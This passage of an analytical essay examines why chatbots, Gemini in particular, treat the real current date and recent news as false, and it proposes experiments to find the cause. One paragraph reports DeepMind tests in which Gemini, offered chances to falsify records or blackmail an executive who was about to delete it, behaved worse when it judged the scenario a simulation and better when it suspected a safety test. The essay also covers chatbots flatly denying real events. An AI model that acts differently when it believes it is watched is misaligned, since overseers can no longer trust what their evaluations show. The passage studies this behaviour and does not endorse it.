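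A model can also hold two ideas of the date at once. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the current year in two ways. The *declarative* year is the average of a model's answers to ten prompts that ask for it. The *associative* year comes from grammar. The researchers had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of past-tense verbs (was, were) with that of present and future ones (is, are, will). The associative year is the first year y for which

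p_y(past) < p_y(future).

They then tested 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, by putting each in the system prompt of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that already had some training with a dated system prompt. The model stated the target year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Among larger models, Qwen3.5-27B did best. It stated the right year every time and matched its verb tense to that year 53.3% of the time.

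Something similar could explain why Gemini treated 2026 as the future even though it could read the date in its prompt. However, most of the target years were decades away, while Gemini had to adjust by only a year or two. When the prompt said 2029, the small model did change its verb tenses to match. The choice between "was" and "is" may also have little to do with how a large model reasons about news.

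An outsider can test Gemini by giving it the date and then setting tasks that depend on the date without mentioning it, such as working out the age of someone born in May 1990 or writing a search query for the latest phones. Google seems to expect trouble with the second task. Tabbit's *Break an Agent task down with structured prompting* reproduces parts of a Google guide, last updated in June 2026, in which Google advises developers to tell Gemini 3 Flash to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, and to add, "Remember it is 2026 this year."

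Only Google can read Gemini's full reasoning and activations. Google could use the lens from Sutradhar and Roger to count falsity words while Gemini reads real news from after its cutoff, older news, and invented news, and then compare the counts. If Gemini internally treats the real recent news as false, the count for that news should be close to the count for invented news.

### Where the starting date comes from

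The next test is whether the model also holds the correct answer. Gemini 3's weights can't contain news from 2026, but they can contain facts that point to a later date. Developers release models months after the training text ends, and people use them for a year or more after that. Gemini 3's data ended around the start of 2025 and the model came out that November, so "It is 2024" was wrong in every conversation a customer could have had with it.

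A tester can ask Gemini in separate conversations when its training text ended, how long after that people usually use a model, and what year it probably is. If Gemini gets the first two right and the third wrong, it has the facts but isn't using them, as in the questions about Einstein and Witten.

A model that isn't given the date doesn't necessarily state a false one. In June 2025, tanaikech (2025), in *Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling*, asked Gemini for the date. The Gemini app gave the right one. Through Google AI Studio and a Python script, neither of which supplied the date, the model replied that it didn't know. When the script put the date in the system instructions, the model used it. This was one developer's check, and nobody disputed the model's answers.

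There is good evidence that training text sets the starting date. Across 13 pretrained models, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the associative year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. When they added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning examples, the model gave the year as 2223, while the one trained on unaltered examples gave 2023. When they instead removed all examples containing numbers of 1,000 or more, the model gave 2021. These were small open models, but it is hard to see why a larger model's starting date would come from anywhere else.

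Outsiders can measure a model's real cutoff by asking about events from successive months and finding where its accuracy drops. *LLMLagBench* (2025) did this for Grok-4, whose accuracy stayed high until late 2024. That matches the November 2024 cutoff given by its developer, xAI. When asked for its cutoff, Grok-4's own answer was November 2023, so a model's answer isn't a reliable substitute for the test.

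### What the canary string shows

People discussing Gemini 3 often mention a different problem with its data. In 2022, the creators of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, put a unique code called a *canary string* in their files so that developers could filter those files out of training text. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a follow-up to a post on "evaluation paranoia" and contamination in Gemini 3, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the string.

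The models must therefore have trained on documents that contain the canary string. This is indirect evidence of benchmark leakage, because blog posts about AI evaluation contain the string too. Google doesn't filter documents by canary string and uses other methods to remove benchmark text. The post's author considers those methods weaker, but someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that they are stronger, because they look for the benchmark questions themselves and so also catch copies that lack the string.

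None of this identifies false text about the date. A leaked benchmark contains questions and, usually, correct answers, which wouldn't particularly lead a model to give the year as 2024. GPT-4 and two older Claude models have also reproduced the string, so the string can't explain why Gemini is unusual.

Leaked text might still contribute indirectly, because a model that has read many tests and discussions of tests may be quicker to conclude that it is being tested. Tice and colleagues' pretraining results make this plausible, but only Google can check it, by retraining Gemini without those documents.

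### Why the cutoff doesn't explain the refusal

All four chatbots in WIRED's test ran on models trained before Maduro's capture, so none could have learned about it in training, whatever their exact cutoffs. But they answered the question about it differently.

In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames the architecture, arguing that pure language models are "inevitably stuck in the past". This is true of the weights, which don't change when news breaks. But an architectural limit on accepting news should also have affected Claude and Gemini, which are built on language models too, and Marcus notes that both answered the question correctly. The limit should also have lasted longer, yet ChatGPT was answering correctly within hours.

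WIRED's test doesn't show that the models respond differently to the same evidence, though, because ChatGPT apparently didn't search and so had no evidence to respond to. Claude and Gemini make a better comparison. Claude stopped expressing doubt when it searched, while in February Gemini's reasoning still expressed doubt about the search results it had retrieved. Even this comparison is loose, because the questions differed and Claude's full reasoning isn't public.

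The cutoff could still partly explain the doubt. In text that ends in January 2025, almost every page describing events in 2026 is a forecast, a novel or a joke. A model trained on such text could reasonably mistake a real report from 2026 for fiction, which would be a statistical limit. But every model with a similar cutoff has this problem, so if Gemini really is more suspicious than Claude, some other difference must be responsible, most likely in post-training.

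Models also tend to behave differently when they simply don't know something. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained not to cite the prompt as their source still tended to cite it for events after their cutoff, because they had no other knowledge of those events. Gemini could likewise have answered that, according to the search results, the year was 2026.

### What the product let the model see

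CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) has a simpler explanation for the Maduro denial. Searching is slow and takes a lot of computing power, so chatbots use an automatic router to select which questions need it. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames inconsistent decisions about when to search.

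By then there was also far more coverage to find, and OpenAI may have patched the system. Marcus suspected this when he got better results a couple of hours after WIRED's test. Either way, the fix was made outside the trained weights.

Perplexity's error had a similar cause. A spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use fewer resources to answer. The reply described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", so the model had probably seen fairly recent text, but not recent enough.

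Routing explains why ChatGPT had no news of the capture, but not why it said the capture hadn't happened. Without a search, it could have said it had no record of one. Training that gives no credit for "I don't know" is a plausible reason for the denial, though nobody has tested it on this case. An outsider could turn search off and ask about several real events from after the cutoff, several invented ones, and some older events the model knows. A model that denies both the real and the invented recent events is treating anything it hasn't heard of as false. The outsider could then tell the model that wrong answers will be penalized and see whether the denials turn into "I don't know". Only OpenAI can check the router's logs from that morning.

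### Suspicion learned in later training

Reinforcement learning often uses artificial settings, with invented companies and emails and simulated tools. Suppose 99 of every 100 training tasks dated after the pretraining cutoff were invented. A model that learned to treat such dates as a sign of simulation would usually be right in training but wrong with nearly every real user. This could happen even if the pretraining text contained no false statements and training never rewarded the model for denying the date.

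Google DeepMind's interpretability team found related behaviour in Gemini. The team ran three sets of tests in which Gemini could, for example, falsify medical records, look up a secret number it was supposed to guess, or blackmail an executive who was about to delete it. A second model read Gemini's full reasoning and rated from 0 to 5 how clearly Gemini treated the situation as different from how it was presented. Gemini often reasoned that it was in a puzzle or a simulation and then behaved worse than usual, but it behaved better when it suspected a trap or a safety test.

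These situations were artificial, however, so Gemini's suspicion was correct. In the date case it was wrong, and Google DeepMind didn't report how often Gemini has such suspicions in ordinary conversations. The team also had full reasoning only for its own model, so it couldn't tell whether Claude or GPT models are equally suspicious. Google could measure how often these false alarms occur and find their origin by giving real recent news to checkpoints from before, during and after reinforcement learning. If artificial tasks taught the suspicion, it should grow during that stage.

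Training against prompt injection is another possible source of Gemini's doubts. Anthropic blames such training for Claude Opus 4.5's silence about fabricated search results. If it also caused Gemini's doubts, they should fall mainly on retrieved text. But in Karpathy's case, Gemini rejected what the user told it and accepted what it found by searching. In February it doubted the search results, but it also treated the date in the prompt as suspicious. Broader training against manipulation by users might explain both cases, but then the hypothesis predicts much less.

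An outsider can test this by putting the same true report in the user's message, the system prompt or a search result, and running each version at least thirty times. Invented reports with the same dates would serve as a control, to check whether the model simply accepts every report.

Overfitting would mean that Gemini learned its training data so closely that it handles unfamiliar material badly. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* describes similar behaviour when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as by claiming that crabs are fictional. Gemini 3 then "may revert to its training data rather than your prompt". A true report from 2026 might seem like a similar contradiction to a model whose data ended a year earlier. The guide doesn't explain the behaviour, but it recommends telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth. If that corrects Gemini's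 answers but it still calls the news simulated in its reasoning, it is following the instruction without believing the news.

Deliberate deception is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. A deceptive model would use the correct date in its reasoning but deny it to the user, and Gemini did roughly the opposite.

| Suspected cause | What it predicts | What people have observed |
|---|---|---|
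| Training cutoff | Models start from an old date and don't know recent events | Yes, but it doesn't predict which models accept new evidence |
| Frozen weights, as an architectural limit | All language models fail until developers retrain them | Claude corrected itself within one reply, and ChatGPT within hours |
| Product settings | The error goes away when search runs or the prompt gives the date | True of ChatGPT and of Karpathy's case, but not of Gemini's reasoning in February |
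| Reinforcement learning in artificial settings | Reasoning calls real events tests or simulations, increasingly so as this training goes on | The reasoning fits; no checkpoint results are public |
| Resistance to prompt injection | More doubt about retrieved text than about the user's own statements | Mixed, with Karpathy's case pointing the other way |
| Overfitting, including to leaked benchmarks | More trouble on test-like prompts than on ordinary ones | Trouble on ordinary news questions; nobody has compared the two |
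| Deliberate deception | Correct reasoning and a false answer | False reasoning and a mostly correct answer |

### Whether newer models still do it

Newer models don't necessarily have later training cutoffs. Google gives a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, and recommends search for anything more recent. If the cutoff were the whole problem, this model should have at least as much trouble with the current date as Gemini 3. Anyone outside Google could test this by asking both models about the same recent news, with search results supplied.

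In spring 2026, ChatGPT was still denying some events. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* recounts an exchange from 22 April in which it said that Zohran Mamdani wasn't mayor of New York, more than a hundred days after he took office, and repeated this when the user corrected it. This is a single anecdote, and it doesn't establish whether search was on. There seems to be no systematic test of models from late 2026, so it's unclear whether they still do this. The instruction in Google's June guide suggests that the company still saw a need to remind its models of the year.

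### Verdict and the missing experiment

The training cutoff almost certainly explains why these models start from an old date. Product settings very probably explain why ChatGPT had no news of Maduro's capture. Its flat denial must have another cause as well, perhaps rewards for giving a definite answer.

Gemini's refusal to accept evidence probably comes from its later training. Reinforcement learning in artificial settings is the best candidate because it predicts the talk of tests and simulations in Gemini's reasoning, but the evidence is circumstantial. Resistance to prompt injection may have contributed. The case for benchmark leakage is weak, and an architectural limit or deliberate deception is unlikely. Nobody has deliberately induced this false belief by each of these routes, so there are no likelihood ratios for turning these judgements into probabilities.

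Only Google can run the most informative missing experiment, which would repeat Gemini's reinforcement learning from the checkpoint just before that stage, in four versions. The first would be unchanged. The second would add real recent news, with true dates, to many of the artificial tasks, so that a late date was no longer a sign that a task was invented. The third would leave out the training against prompt injection, and the fourth would make both changes. Google would then give each resulting model real and invented reports of other events from after the cutoff, and count how often the model called each kind fake in its full reasoning.

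If the second version accepts the real reports and still doubts the invented ones, the artificial tasks were a cause. If the third version does this, the injection training was a cause. If only the fourth does, either kind of training alone was enough to produce the suspicion. If all four still call real news fake, the most likely remaining cause is the pretraining text, in which nearly everything written about 2026 was speculation or fiction.
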